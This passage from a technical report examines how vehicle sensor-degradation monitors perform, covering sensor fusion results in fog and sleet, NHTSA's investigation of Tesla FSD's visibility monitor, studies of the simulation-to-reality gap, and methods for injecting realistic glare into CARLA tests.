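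**The monitor raises too many alarms.** In the spray example, the single-frame monitor raised an alarm every two seconds. A driver would probably stop reacting to the alarms, and an engineer would be tempted to raise the threshold until they stopped. Either response would also cause important alarms to be missed.

Some of these alarms may correctly flag a degraded sensor when the car is not in danger. Panwar and colleagues trained another detector on foggy images, and at 165 and 100 metres' visibility it scored at least as well as the original detector did in clear air. If a developer adds foggy images to the driving system's training data but not to the monitor's, a monitor that flags unfamiliar input will keep raising alarms in fog that the car can now handle.

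### What a second kind of sensor adds

A second sensor is most useful if it fails at different times from the first. If the monitor in the dirty-lens example used radar and missed 10% of pedestrians whatever the state of the camera, it would miss more than the camera monitor's average of 3.95%. But the driving system and the monitor would both miss a pedestrian in only 0.4% of encounters, compared with 1.8% when they share the camera. Most of that benefit would be lost if the weather that covers the lens also raised the radar monitor's miss rate to 40%, because both would then miss a pedestrian in 1.3% of encounters.

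The K-Radar results show the value and the limits of combining sensors. The table gives average precision for four set-ups, taken from Peng and colleagues' review.

| Sensors and network | Normal | Fog | Sleet | Heavy snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radar and camera (EchoFusion) | 51.5 | 55.0 | 14.2 | 40.2 |
| Radar and LiDAR (3D-LRF) | 81.2 | 86.1 | 49.5 | 67.2 |
| Radar and LiDAR (ASF) | 86.6 | 90.7 | 80.0 | 77.5 |
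| Radar, LiDAR and camera (ASF) | 87.0 | 90.7 | 80.0 | 77.4 |

In sleet, EchoFusion scored far below the basic radar detector, which reached 41.5 without a camera. The networks differ in design, so the camera may not be the only cause, but a bad image can clearly do harm if the network keeps relying on it. ASF and 3D-LRF use the same two kinds of sensor, but ASF was designed to cope with degraded or missing sensors, and its score fell much less in sleet. How a system combines its sensors can therefore matter as much as how many it has. Adding a camera to ASF made almost no difference, but this test did not include reading traffic lights, which requires a camera.

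Radar provides only coarse geometry, according to *ObsDriveBench* (2026), a benchmark for driving in bad weather. It may detect a stationary car in fog without showing clearly whether the car is in the lane or beside it, a distinction a monitor needs to avoid unnecessary stops. In Panwar and colleagues' simulated fog, adding radar to camera and LiDAR raised the detection score by only about one percentage point, and the gain was smallest in the densest fog. Their radar covered less than half of the labelled vehicles and did not record echo strength, so a better one might have helped more.

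Several common conditions impair more than one sensor:

| Condition | Camera | LiDAR | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense fog | Strong loss of contrast | Strong loss of range, false points | Hardly affected |
| Spray | Loss of contrast, water on the glass | False objects, blocked view | Less affected |
| Low sun | Overexposed areas | More background noise | Not affected |
| Darkness | Strong loss | Hardly affected | Not affected |
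| Sleet and heavy snow | Often blocked | Strong loss | Some loss |

*RAF* (2026), which describes another way to combine the three sensors, sorted K-Radar's 58 recordings by the state of the camera image. In nine of them, snow, rain or fog hid every object from the camera, and the LiDAR and radar may also have been degraded. In another 28, part of the image was still usable, and a monitor that switched the camera off in bad weather would discard that part.

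In real fog, a majority vote can wrongly identify the radar as the faulty sensor. A monitor that compares sensors therefore needs separate evidence about each one, such as the missing echoes from the road surface, so that it can give less weight to the camera and the LiDAR even when they agree.

Simulated tests can overstate radar's performance even when they add weather. *4D Radar Meets LiDAR and Camera* (2026) adds fog and rain to the camera and LiDAR data in a CARLA dataset but leaves the radar perfect, because no validated model of radar degradation was available. That is reasonable for fog, but it gives little evidence of how radar performs with wet snow on its cover. Adding sensors also doesn't protect against faults in the parts they share. A wrong clock can shift the data from all of them, and a bent roof rack can turn the camera and the LiDAR by the same angle, so that they agree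 on the wrong position.

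## How did one degradation monitor perform on public roads?

Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised) or FSD, has a degradation monitor that should detect when the sensors no longer see well enough. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has been investigating FSD since October 2024 because of crashes in glare, fog and airborne dust. In the crashes NHTSA had reviewed by March 2026, the monitor failed to detect the poor visibility or alerted the driver only just before impact. NHTSA's summaries, letters and memo on the case, the latest from 6 August 2026, contain no finding of a defect.

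FSD steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver has to supervise it constantly and take over when it fails. An alert from the monitor helps only if the driver notices it in time to act.

### The change to cameras alone

Tesla's cars once used radar as well as cameras. Motor Authority reports that Tesla delivered the Model 3 and Model Y without radar in North America from May 2021, and the Model S and Model X from February 2022. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* reports that Tesla also switched off the radar in older cars that still had one. It quotes Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, who explained that vision had become so good that radar "actually reduced SNR" (signal-to-noise ratio). A poor sensor can make a combined system worse, but in the K-Radar results for sleet the weak sensor was probably the camera, not the radar.

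The change immediately affected the cars' safety ratings. Krisher (2021) reported for the Associated Press that the magazine Consumer Reports withdrew its "Top Pick" status from Model 3 and Model Y cars built after 27 April 2021. NHTSA stopped listing the two models as having automatic emergency braking and forward collision warning.

Tesla developed the degradation monitor when it began the change in mid-2021, and sent it to new and existing cars as a software update. Because FSD uses only cameras, the monitor has no radar data to compare with the camera images, and it presumably estimates visibility from the same images that the driving system uses.

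### Nine crashes

NHTSA opened the case with a preliminary evaluation (PE24031) and upgraded it to an engineering analysis (EA26002) 17 months later. The table compares the opening summaries of the two stages, which NHTSA published in 2024 and 2026 under the same title, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*.

| | Preliminary evaluation | Engineering analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Opened | 17 October 2024 | 18 March 2026 |
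| Cars covered (estimate) | 2,410,002 | 3,203,754 |
| Crashes | 4 | 9 |
| Deaths | 1 | 1 |
| Suspected problem | FSD does not react appropriately to reduced visibility | The monitor does not detect the degraded state and warn the driver appropriately |

NHTSA's definition of reduced visibility covers only conditions that the car can't clear by itself. It excludes ordinary rain and darkness, which the wipers and headlights can handle.

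On 28 November 2023, a Tesla with FSD engaged struck and killed a pedestrian. Tesla submitted its crash report to NHTSA on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the monitor the next day. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

Tesla analysed the nine crashes and told NHTSA that the update may have affected three of them if it had been installed at the time. Affecting a crash does not necessarily mean preventing it, since a driver who is alerted earlier may still not brake in time. Nine crashes are also too few for a reliable percentage. Even if they were a random sample of such crashes, three in nine would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 7% to 70%. NHTSA is concerned about the updated monitor as well as the original.

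NHTSA also learned from Tesla's answers of other crashes in similar conditions, in which the monitor did not detect the degraded state or did not give the driver enough time to react. In each of these crashes, FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it, according to NHTSA's summary closing the preliminary evaluation. The driving system and the monitor failed together, as one would expect if both depend on the same degraded images.

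There may be more cases. Tesla said that limitations in its data and labelling had kept it from searching uniformly for crashes with FSD engaged, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting. NHTSA planned to examine six more recent incidents. Its *Opening Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2026), which would list owners' complaints about the problem, has no entries. Drivers who never received an alert may not know they should have.

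The monitor's miss rate cannot be calculated from these crashes, because NHTSA selected only cases that went wrong. If the monitor warned a driver in fog and the driver took over safely, there would be no crash report. The summaries also don't give the total number of dangerous losses of visibility. Nine misses would be 10% of 90 such events but 0.1% of 9,000.

### How much time does an alert need to leave?

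A car travelling at speed v and braking at a constant rate a stops in a distance of v²/(2a). At 25 metres per second (90 km/h) and a braking rate of 6 metres per second squared, that is 625/12, or 52 metres. If fog hides a stationary car until it is 60 metres away, only 8 metres remain for detecting it, alerting the driver and applying the brakes. The moving car covers those 8 metres in about 0.3 seconds, which is less time than a driver needs to react.

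The next table shows the effect of longer delays between the obstacle becoming visible and the brakes taking hold.

| Delay before braking | Distance needed at 90 km/h | Highest speed that allows a stop within 60 m |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 s | 60 m | 90 km/h |
| 1 s | 77 m | 77 km/h |
| 1.5 s | 90 m | 69 km/h |
| 2.5 s | 115 m | 57 km/h |
| 4 s | 152 m | 43 km/h |

At 90 km/h in this fog, a monitor that reacts only when an obstacle appears is too late for the driver to avoid hitting it. The monitor has to react to the fog itself, early enough for the driver to slow down before an obstacle appears. If it takes one second to recognise the fog and the driver takes another 1.5 seconds to start braking, the car travels about 63 metres at full speed, which is further than the driver can see.

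NHTSA's summaries do not give the exact timing of the alerts that came "immediately before the crash". For example, at 90 km/h, an alert one second before impact would reach the driver 25 metres from the obstacle. Even with full braking from that instant, the car would hit it at 65 km/h. SelfOracle's evaluation would have counted such a late alert as a miss.

If the vehicle ahead is driving at 15 metres per second instead of standing still, the gap closes at only 10 metres per second, and the driver has more time to start braking, about five seconds. The same slow alert could therefore cause a crash at the end of a queue even if it had caused no noticeable problem in flowing traffic.

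### What NHTSA asked Tesla to measure

NHTSA's first letter, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024), had asked for the number of visibility alerts in each crash drive and the time between the last alert and the crash. The second, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), sent on 2 July 2026, has 24 questions and splits the warning process into intervals. For each condition in which FSD hands control back, and for each level of severity, Tesla has to state the time

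1. from the obstruction first coming into view to the monitor recognising it,
2. from recognition to the decision to keep FSD engaged or disengage it,
3. from the first detection to an alert,
4. from the alert to disengagement.

The second and third intervals overlap because both begin when the monitor detects the problem. The driver gets the warning after the first and third have passed. With invented values of 2 seconds for the first interval, 0.5 for the third and 3 for the fourth, a car at 90 km/h would travel 63 metres before the alert and another 75 metres before FSD disengaged. NHTSA also wants to know whether the car brakes or steers during this time. If the car slowed as soon as the monitor recognised fog, the driver's delay would be less dangerous.

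If the monitor cannot recognise a condition at all, the first interval never ends, so a faster or more prominent alert would not help. NHTSA asked Tesla to list these conditions separately.

Tesla must also give the maximum range at which FSD can detect an object, the maximum range at which it can classify one, and how accurately it measures relative speed. NHTSA wants each value for clear air, fog, smoke and glare, along with the visibility or fog density where known. A detection range in fog could replace the 60 metres in the calculation above to give the car's maximum safe speed. If Tesla has no such measurements, it must explain how it expects performance to differ from clear conditions, and on what basis.

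NHTSA also asked for the counts needed to calculate miss and false-alarm rates for two versions of the monitor, which Tesla calls Legacy Vision Failsafe and Vision Failsafe Ranker. It requested each version's alarm thresholds and the number of fog, glare and dust examples in its training and test data. The resulting rates would describe performance on Tesla's test data and might differ on the road. NHTSA asked about every update since April 2023 that reduced false detections and unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and whether any of them had made the monitor miss more real cases.

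In 2024, Tesla also changed the "FSD Degraded" message from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA asked Tesla why it made these changes and requested any study of how they affected drivers' ability to respond. Without a chime, a false alert annoys drivers less, but a driver looking away from the screen may miss a correct one.

A second monitor uses a cabin camera to check the driver's attention. According to Tesla's owner's manual, as cited by Digital Trends, this monitoring does not activate if sunglasses hide the driver's eyes. Drivers often wear sunglasses in low sun, so the same glare that impairs the road cameras could also leave the car unable to check whether the driver, its fallback, is paying attention.

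NHTSA requested emails, test records and safety assessments related to "Radar Saves Us", an internal document that Tesla had submitted during the preliminary evaluation. NHTSA considers the document relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) connects the request to Tesla's decision to remove radar. NHTSA did not disclose the document's conclusions in its letter.

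### Tesla's position

Tesla maintains that FSD requires active supervision and does not make the car autonomous, but its public messages have been less cautious. In its letter, NHTSA cites a post in which Tesla wrote that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". It also cites Musk's reply to someone who had said the system struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight, in which he wrote that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions." NHTSA asked whether these statements match the system's tested capabilities.

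Tesla said in an April 2025 earnings call that it had developed a method, "direct photon-counting", that eliminates degradation from glare. NHTSA has asked for a technical description and test results. To work, the method would have to obtain usable data before the sun overexposes the image. Even if it solved glare completely, fog and dust would still degrade the images.

Tesla also points to its overall crash record. Teslarati's *Tesla plans big safety improvements for Full Self-Driving v15* (2026) reports Tesla's figures of 5.1 to 5.7 million miles between major collisions with FSD engaged, against an estimated US average of 699,000. The FSD figures are 2.4 to 2.7 times those for Teslas that people drove themselves with active safety features. Neither comparison isolates fog or glare, so the monitor could often fail in those conditions even if the overall crash rate is low. The monthly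 mileage that NHTSA requested would not settle this either, because Tesla has to break it down by driving mode and car model but not by weather.

### Where the investigation stands

The crashes are evidence that a degradation monitor can fail on public roads, but they do not show that simulator tests gave Tesla false confidence. NHTSA's documents do not say that Tesla validated the monitor only in simulation. NHTSA has requested Tesla's tests and simulations related to the suspected defect, and any validation in poor visibility from before or after the 2021 change. This material could show what Tesla knew when it released the monitor.

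Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the 24 questions, including those on "Radar Saves Us", the individual crashes, past tests and false braking. The answers on timing and detection distances were still due in August. The memo predates both deadlines, and NHTSA's earlier documents contain none of the requested measurements. Electrek describes an engineering analysis as the last investigative step, and Jalopnik notes that a recall often follows. Digital Trends still treated the investigation as open in October 2026.

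## How well do simulated results agree with physical tests?

Simulated and physical tests agree only partly, and the evidence is about driving systems rather than safety monitors. In a study of a small physical car and its virtual copy, 29% of the test drives that passed in simulation failed on the real track.

Simulated and physical tests can agree at three levels. Sensor data agree if the simulated image or laser scan resembles the real one. Driving behaviour agrees if the car steers, brakes and positions itself in the same way. Verdicts agree if the same test passes in both or fails in both.

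Agreement at one level does not guarantee agreement at the next. Suppose a simulated car brakes from 50 km/h and stops half a metre in front of a pedestrian. If the real car starts braking 0.04 seconds later, it travels another 0.56 metres and hits the pedestrian, even if every simulated image was perfect. If the simulated car stops with ten metres to spare, the test can give the same result even when the images are quite wrong.

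### What researchers have measured

Lambertenghi and colleagues surveyed research on the reality gap, the difference between simulated and physical driving tests. In May 2026 they searched the Scopus database for English-language publications since 2018 and found 4,195. They removed 1,009 whose peer review they could not verify, divided the rest among three reviewers, and kept 235 studies that measure the gap or try to reduce it. CARLA was the most common simulator, with 45 studies. They left out industrial reports, so they may have missed comparisons made by carmakers.

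Of the 235 studies, 179 (76%) try to reduce the gap, for example with better sensor models or by mixing real and virtual traffic. The other 56 aim only to measure it. Of the 103 that aim only to reduce it, 15 do not properly test whether their method works.

The next table shows what the studies measured. A study can appear in more than one row.

| Kind of measurement | Studies |
|---|---|
| Sensor data or perception | 107 |
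| Driving behaviour, such as speed or path | 96 |
| Vehicle dynamics, such as acceleration | 37 |
| Safety outcomes, such as collisions | 34 |
| No measurement reported | 23 |

Only 61 studies used at least two of the first four kinds, and three used all four. Eight reported how often the car passed or failed, or how often the automation disengaged. A study with several kinds of measurement may still not show that a difference in the images changed the driving and that this change altered the verdict. Lambertenghi and colleagues could not determine how many studies showed both.

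They also warn that using real content in a test does not make its result realistic. A recording of a real street can support a claim about detecting pedestrians, but not about keeping the lane, which needs a closed-loop test. In 55 studies, the scene, sensing and vehicle control in the comparison were all real, and 50 included physical experiments.

Two well-known studies on the map show how the levels differ. Fremont, Kim and colleagues' *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) specified scenarios in simulation and repeated matching ones with a full-size car. It compared the car's path and collisions, so it covers both behaviour and outcomes. Manivasagam, Bârsan and colleagues' *Towards Zero Domain Gap* (2023) examined how closely a LiDAR simulator reproduces real sensing. It measured object detection and errors in the planned or driven path, but Lambertenghi and colleagues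 do not list it among the studies with safety outcomes.

The map has no separate category for safety monitors, though an individual study might include one as part of a larger system. Its categories of tested systems include camera perception (40 studies), complete driving systems (37) and vehicle control (36), and another 89 studies tested no driving function. Lambertenghi and colleagues mention SelfOracle only in their discussion, where they suggest that such monitors could help detect when road conditions have changed enough to require new comparisons. Evidence on degraded sensors is also limited, since only three studies used a chamber with artificial fog, rain or spray.

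Other researchers can rarely recheck the comparisons because four in five studies released no code, data or other test material. Only seven released a dataset.

### A small car and its digital twin

Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) directly compared verdicts from simulated and physical tests in *Mind the Gap!* They used a Donkey Car, an open-source model one-sixteenth the size of a real car, and its digital twin, a virtual copy in a simulator. The physical car drove at up to 1.4 metres per second on an 11-metre track without traffic. The researchers built the virtual track from a photograph of the real one and gave both cameras the same field of view, height and frame rate.

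The researchers trained three neural networks, DAVE-2, Chauffeur and Epoch, to keep the car on the track by imitating a human driver. They trained each design twice, once on simulated images and once on real ones. The simulated and physical cars therefore used differently trained networks, which may explain some of the differences between the cars.

In ordinary conditions, all the networks completed 50 laps without leaving the track. The distributions of their steering angles were statistically indistinguishable between simulation and the physical tests. The car's position on the track differed, by an amount that ranged from negligible for Epoch to large for Chauffeur. Comparing only steering angles would have missed these differences.

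The physical car's path also looked less smooth, with more frequent corrections. Stocco and colleagues suggest noisier images and delays in the mechanical parts as possible causes. Their measuring method may also have made the path look more jagged than it was. The simulator provided the car's exact position, but on the real track another neural network estimated it from the camera images, with an average error of 2.3 centimetres.

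### Similar totals, different verdicts

The researchers then degraded the camera images with 19 software filters, including blur, noise, fog and changes in brightness. They tested each filter at five strengths with three networks, which gave 285 combinations, and the car drove one lap per combination in each environment. A drive failed if the car left the track, even if it returned.

The failure rate was similar in simulation (69%) and on the real track (72%). The table shows how the individual verdicts matched. The lower row, calculated by subtraction, is approximate because the study gives 88 simulated passes in one place and 86 in another.

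| | Passed on the real track | Failed on the real track |
|---|---|---|
| Passed in simulation | 61 | 25 |
| Failed in simulation | About 18 | About 180 |

The simulator correctly predicted the track result in about 85% of cases, but always predicting failure would have been correct in 72%. About nine in ten simulated failures also occurred on the real track. Simulated passes were less reliable, since 25 of the 86 cars that passed in simulation later failed on the track. These are the cases of false confidence behind the 29% figure at the start of this section.

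Agreement was lower when Stocco and colleagues compared how badly each drive failed. Their severity score depended on how soon the car left the track and whether it returned. The score was the same in 58% of the combinations, worse on the real track in 27% and worse in simulation in 15%. Measured agreement therefore depends partly on how finely the tester divides the outcomes.

The type of filter also mattered:

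| Filter | Passed in simulation | Passed on the real track |
|---|---|---|
| Lower image resolution | 30 of 45 (67%) | 35 of 45 (78%) |
| Brightness, contrast or colour | 18 of 45 (40%) | 7 of 45 (16%) |
| Blur | 21 of 75 (28%) | 13 of 75 (17%) |
| Noise | 15 of 60 (25%) | 17 of 60 (28%) |
| Fog, frost, snow or rain | 4 of 60 (7%) | 7 of 60 (12%) |

Changes in brightness, contrast and colour produced the largest difference between simulated and physical results. The simulated light stayed constant, but real light varies, so the filter may have pushed real images that were already slightly too bright or dark beyond what the network could handle.

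The simulated and physical weather results agree quite well, but the physical car never drove in fog. In both environments, software added the fog to clear camera images. The results therefore show how a simulated and a real car respond to the same artificial filter, not whether simulated fog has the same effect as real fog. Each combination also ran only once in each environment. Results can vary between runs of the same test, both in physical tests and in CARLA, so chance probably accounts for some of the mismatches.

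The simulator overstated the effect of one kind of attack. Stocco and colleagues added small patterns to the images, calculated to push the steering left or right. Results were worse in simulation than on the real track in 16 of 36 combinations and better in none. The researchers think the natural variation in real images disrupted the patterns. Adding noise to a simulator might therefore produce fewer failures under this kind of attack, rather than more.

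*Mind the Gap!* is an early study of one small car on one track. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco's *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) also compared simulated and physical tests, using a small vehicle, cameras and LiDAR. Lambertenghi and colleagues cite both studies as evidence that failures found in simulation may only partly carry over to the physical vehicle.

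### What simulated uncertainty predicted

Stocco and colleagues also tested whether uncertainty in the simulator could predict failures on the real track, which is close to a monitor's task. They used Monte Carlo dropout, measuring uncertainty as the variance in one network's steering angles over repeated forward passes. They then split the 86 drives that had passed in simulation at the median uncertainty.

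| Uncertainty in simulation | Drives | Failures on the real track |
|---|---|---|
| Above the median | 42 | 21 (50%) |
| Below the median | 44 | 4 (9%) |

The simulated car had passed all these tests, but the physical car was more likely to fail the ones where the simulated car had been uncertain. A developer with little track time could have tested only those 42 cases and found 21 of the 25 failures.

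The paper reports 5% missed failures, which is four out of all 86 drives, or 16% of the 25 drives that failed. The false-alarm rate is 34%, because 21 of the 61 drives that succeeded on the real track were above the median. The researchers also tried the car's position on the track as a predictor, and it did not work. The result for uncertainty could therefore be partly luck, and it would be worth checking on another track.

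The uncertainty was averaged over a whole simulated lap rather than monitored as the car drove, so it identified dangerous conditions but not the moment before a failure. It also cannot provide an alarm threshold for the physical car. In ordinary driving, all three networks had higher uncertainty on the physical car than in simulation, though the difference was negligible for DAVE-2 and large for Epoch. A threshold that rarely caused an alarm in simulation could cause many more with Epoch on the real track.

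### When simulators disagree with each other

Physical tests are expensive, so some researchers first check whether a failure also occurs in another simulator. In an example from Sorokin and colleagues, the same lane-keeping network drove along a 70-metre road with three bends. It stayed in its lane in Udacity's simulator but left it in Donkey Car's simulator and in BeamNG, which is known for detailed vehicle physics. At least one of these results must differ from what a real car would do.

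The MultiSim method searches for roads on which the car fails in both of two simulators. It starts with random roads and drives the car on each one in both simulators. It measures how far the car strays from the centre of the lane in each, and how much the two results differ. It then combines and alters the most promising roads, replaces some of the poorest with new random ones, and repeats the process until time runs out.

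The researchers called a failure valid if it occurred in all three simulators. When they searched with a single simulator, 47% of the failures were valid on average. MultiSim raised this to 70%. An older method, which searches in two simulators separately and merges the results, reached 65%. The researchers also trained a classifier to predict which roads the simulators would disagree about, so that MultiSim could skip those roads and find the first valid failure sooner.

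More than half the failures from a single simulator were therefore specific to one or two simulators. These failures may still be real. If only one simulator draws low sun accurately, it may be the only one to reveal a real failure in glare, and a search for failures that several simulators share would give that one low priority. Simulators can also agree and all be wrong, for example because none of them models dirt on the lens.

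Sorokin and colleagues did not test the roads with a physical car. *Two is better than one* (Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues, 2024) gives some evidence that the older method it describes can predict outcomes outside the simulators it uses. Two simulators together predicted the failures of a small car's digital twin better than either one alone. The digital twin is also a simulation, and Lambertenghi and colleagues therefore caution that agreement between simulators does not establish agreement with physical tests.

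For a safety monitor, a second simulator is most useful for investigating a missed warning. If a monitor fails to warn of a pedestrian in CARLA but warns in time in another simulator, the engineer should look for a fault in the CARLA images before changing the monitor. A monitor that warns in time in both simulators could still miss the pedestrian on a real road.

### Why a ranking may carry over when the rates do not

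A simulator can correctly identify the better of two systems even if it gets both failure rates wrong. Suppose system A fails in a share s_A of simulated tests and system B in a larger share s_B. Moving to the real track changes these rates by g_A and g_B. The difference on the real track is then

(s_B + g_B) − (s_A + g_A) = (s_B − s_A) + (g_B − g_A).

If both rates rise by the same amount on the real track, the last bracket is zero and the difference does not change. System A stays ahead unless its rate rises enough more than B's to erase its lead.

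For example, suppose monitor A misses 5% of failures in CARLA and monitor B misses 15%. If real sensors add 10 percentage points to both, the rates become 15% and 25%. A's miss rate triples, but A still misses fewer failures than B. Now suppose A relies on a camera, B relies on radar, and the physical tests take place in low sun. If A's miss rate rises 25 points above its CARLA rate and B's rises two, A misses 30% and B misses 17%. The ranking reverses because real sensors in low sun affect A much more than B.

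Both outcomes occur in the results of Stocco and colleagues. Across all the image filters, the three networks kept their order:

| Network | Failures in simulation | Failures on the real track |
|---|---|---|
| DAVE-2 | 57 of 95 (60%) | 66 of 95 (69%) |
| Chauffeur | 63 of 95 (66%) | 68 of 95 (72%) |
| Epoch | 77 of 95 (81%) | 72 of 95 (76%) |

DAVE-2 was still the best on the real track, but its lead over Epoch shrank from 21 percentage points to six, and the differences there are small enough to be due to chance. When only brightness, contrast and colour were changed, Epoch went from last to first. In simulation, DAVE-2 passed seven of 15 drives, Chauffeur six and Epoch five. On the real track, DAVE-2 and Chauffeur passed one each, and Epoch still passed five. A developer who relied on the simulated results would have chosen the wrong network for a car that has to cope with changing light.

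A CARLA ranking of two systems is most credible when they use the same sensors and their results differ by a large margin. Physical tests of both systems in the conditions most likely to affect them differently would show whether the ranking holds.

### What a paired test of a monitor has to compare

In a paired test, the same scenario runs in simulation and physically, and the tester compares the outcomes case by case. For a driving system, the main question is whether it failed in each place. A monitor's result also depends on when it raised an alarm, so there are more ways to disagree:

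| In simulation | In the physical test | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Failure, alarm in time | Failure, no alarm in time | Simulation hid a miss |
| No failure | Failure, no alarm in time | Simulation hid both the failure and the miss |
| Failure, no alarm in time | Failure, alarm in time | The simulator may have caused the miss |
| No failure, no alarm | No failure, alarm | Simulation hid a false alarm |
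| Failure, alarm in time | No failure, alarm | A correct alarm became a false one |

To fill in this table, the tester has to know whether the car would have failed without help. If an alarm makes the car brake, the tester can't tell whether the pedestrian was in danger. The monitor should therefore record its alarms without acting on them, and the physical test needs a soft dummy or a small vehicle so that a collision does no harm. Separate runs with the fallback switched on can show whether an alarm prevents the collision.

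The software and the alarm threshold must be identical in the simulator and the physical test. Otherwise the results will reflect differences between two systems as well as the reality gap, as may have happened with the Donkey Car, whose networks were trained separately. The tester also has to measure the conditions, because two tests labelled "fog" are poorly matched if visibility is 40 metres in one and 100 metres in the other.

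Comparing all three levels helps because a matching verdict can hide differences in the sensor data or the alarm's timing. Suppose the monitor raises its alarm 2 seconds before impact in simulation and 1.2 seconds before impact on the track. If the car needs 1 second to avoid the collision, both alarms are in time and the verdicts match. At a higher speed, where the car needs 1.5 seconds, the track alarm would come too late and count as a miss with the same alarm times.

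The raw risk scores are useful for the same reason. If physical scores are consistently lower than simulated ones, the threshold is probably wrong even if the monitor hasn't missed anything yet. If a monitor uses a network's internal activity, the tester should compare that activity too. Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that real and simulated images can look alike but still produce different activity.

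Simulated and physical runs are harder to compare in closed-loop tests because once the simulated car brakes slightly earlier than the physical one, the cars are in different places and receive different images. The tester can align the two runs by distance to the obstacle instead of by time, or feed both sets of recorded images to the monitor afterwards. Playing back the recordings shows whether the monitor's scores differ for comparable images, but live runs are needed to test whether the whole system behaves the same way.

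Each scenario needs several runs both in simulation and in physical tests. If the monitor raises its alarm in time in seven of ten physical runs and eight of ten simulated ones, the difference could easily be chance. At those nearly equal rates, one physical run and one simulated run would have a 38% probability of different outcomes.

Measured agreement also depends on the choice of scenarios. When an obstacle is in plain view 100 metres away, almost any monitor will produce the same output in simulation and in a physical test, so a test set full of such scenes would show excellent agreement. Lambertenghi and colleagues recommend reporting routine scenes separately from those close to the boundary between passing and failing. For a monitor, these borderline scenes are ones where the risk score barely reaches the threshold or the alarm comes just in time, such as when a pedestrian emerges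 from fog near the car's stopping distance.

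## How can realistic degradation be added to the tests?

A tester can add realistic degradation by corrupting the simulator's sensor data before it reaches the driving system and the monitor, then increasing the corruption until the monitor fails. The corruption has to match recordings from real sensors in strength and timing. For example, to test a camera monitor, a tester can add sun glare to the simulated images, based on recordings of real glare, and strengthen it until the monitor fails.

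### Freeze the monitor and list the conditions

Suppose the averaging monitor that missed a one-second burst of glare at a tunnel exit uses the same front camera as the driving system. Its risk score is 0.20 when the camera is clean and 0.40 when the sun has blinded the camera. The monitor averages the score over the last three seconds and raises an alarm when the average is above 0.316.

The tester freezes the software, the averaging window and the threshold before the first degraded run. If the tester lowers the threshold after seeing misses in glare, those runs can no longer be used to measure how the monitor performs in new glare. A developer may still make the change, but then needs new runs in both glare and clear weather.

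The operating domain determines which degradations belong in the test. For a car that drives on country roads by day, these would include low sun, fog, spray and a dirty lens. The tester can use the date, time and road direction to work out which parts of a route to test for glare. A level camera with a vertical view of 40 degrees has the sun in its image only when the sun is less than 20 degrees above the horizon. If its horizontal view is 90 degrees, the car must also be heading within 45 degrees of the sun. These limits need a margin because stray light from just outside the image can also cause glare.

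### Fit the glare to recordings

The tester next drives towards low sun with the real camera and measures how strong the glare is, how quickly it builds up and how long it lasts. One measure of strength is the share of pixels at their maximum value. The speed of build-up depends largely on the road. When a car leaves the shadow of a building, glare appears almost at once. On a bend with a radius of 115 metres, a car at 20 metres per second turns 10 degrees every second, so if the glare builds up while the sun moves 20 degrees towards the middle of the image, the build-up takes two seconds.

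A common shortcut is to paint a bright spot onto the image. *Simulating Refractive Distortions and Weather-Induced Artifacts for Resource-Constrained Autonomous Perception* (2025) uses this formula to imitate sun glare on South African roads:

new value = I + 255·β·e^(−d²/(2r²)), limited to 255

Here I is the original pixel value, β the strength of the glare, d the distance from the centre of the spot, and r its radius, about 0.3 times the image diagonal. In an 800 by 600 pixel image, r is 300 pixels. With β at 0.5, background pixels with a value of 150 that lie within 187 pixels of the centre reach the maximum. But the pixels of a dark pedestrian, with a value of 60, rise to at most 188, so the pedestrian still stands out against the white background.

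A real camera would also lower its exposure as the sun entered the image, darkening everything else. The formula leaves this out. It also places the spot at random in the upper part of the image, so the spot's position may be inconsistent with the shadows.

Measuring the sensor gives a better model. For *VisionSIM* (2026), a simulator of robot sensors, researchers measured how an infrared sensor spreads a bright point across its image. They switched off its transmitter, shone an infrared torch at a single pixel through a small opening, and repeated this at 49 positions. The simulator interpolates between these measurements. The researchers compared its output with real captures and attributed part of the remaining error to a background tarpaulin they could not reproduce accurately. A tester could measure a car camera in the same way with a small, bright lamp, but would still need recorded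 drives to determine when the degradation starts and how long it lasts.

Agreement between two programs is weaker evidence of realism than agreement with a real camera. *SOLAS* (2025) adds the blur of a real type of lens to simulated fisheye images from a car. Its optical calculations differed from those of a standard industrial program by an average of about 0.023. This supports the calculations, but a particular camera's blur may differ if its lens is misaligned or scratched.

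The fit also depends on how the tester measures similarity. The LiDAR fog model by Teufel and colleagues, for example, has two versions. The first was fitted by comparing the positions of neighbouring points in the real and simulated scans, and the second by comparing how many points lay at each distance. At 80 metres' visibility, the first version removes or displaces 70% of the points on a surface 10 metres away, and the second 42%. A monitor might pass with one version and fail with the other, so the tester should run both and report the difference as uncertainty.

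### Inject it before the data divide

The corruption program should alter CARLA's camera image before it reaches the driving system and the monitor, so that both receive the same degraded image. If only the monitor's image had added glare, the driving system would keep braking for pedestrians and every alarm would count as false. If only the driving system's image had it, the monitor would have a clean image that it would not get in a real car. The ground truth used for scoring stays uncorrupted.

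The other sensors have to match the glare. The tester sets CARLA's sun to the same position as the glare so that the shadows agree, and turns off CARLA's own lens flare to avoid adding the effect twice. A camera facing away from the sun gets no glare. The LiDAR gets more background noise, and the radar data stay unchanged. The simulator should also wait for the program to finish each image so that the test doesn't include an accidental delay.

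### Increase the strength and vary the onset

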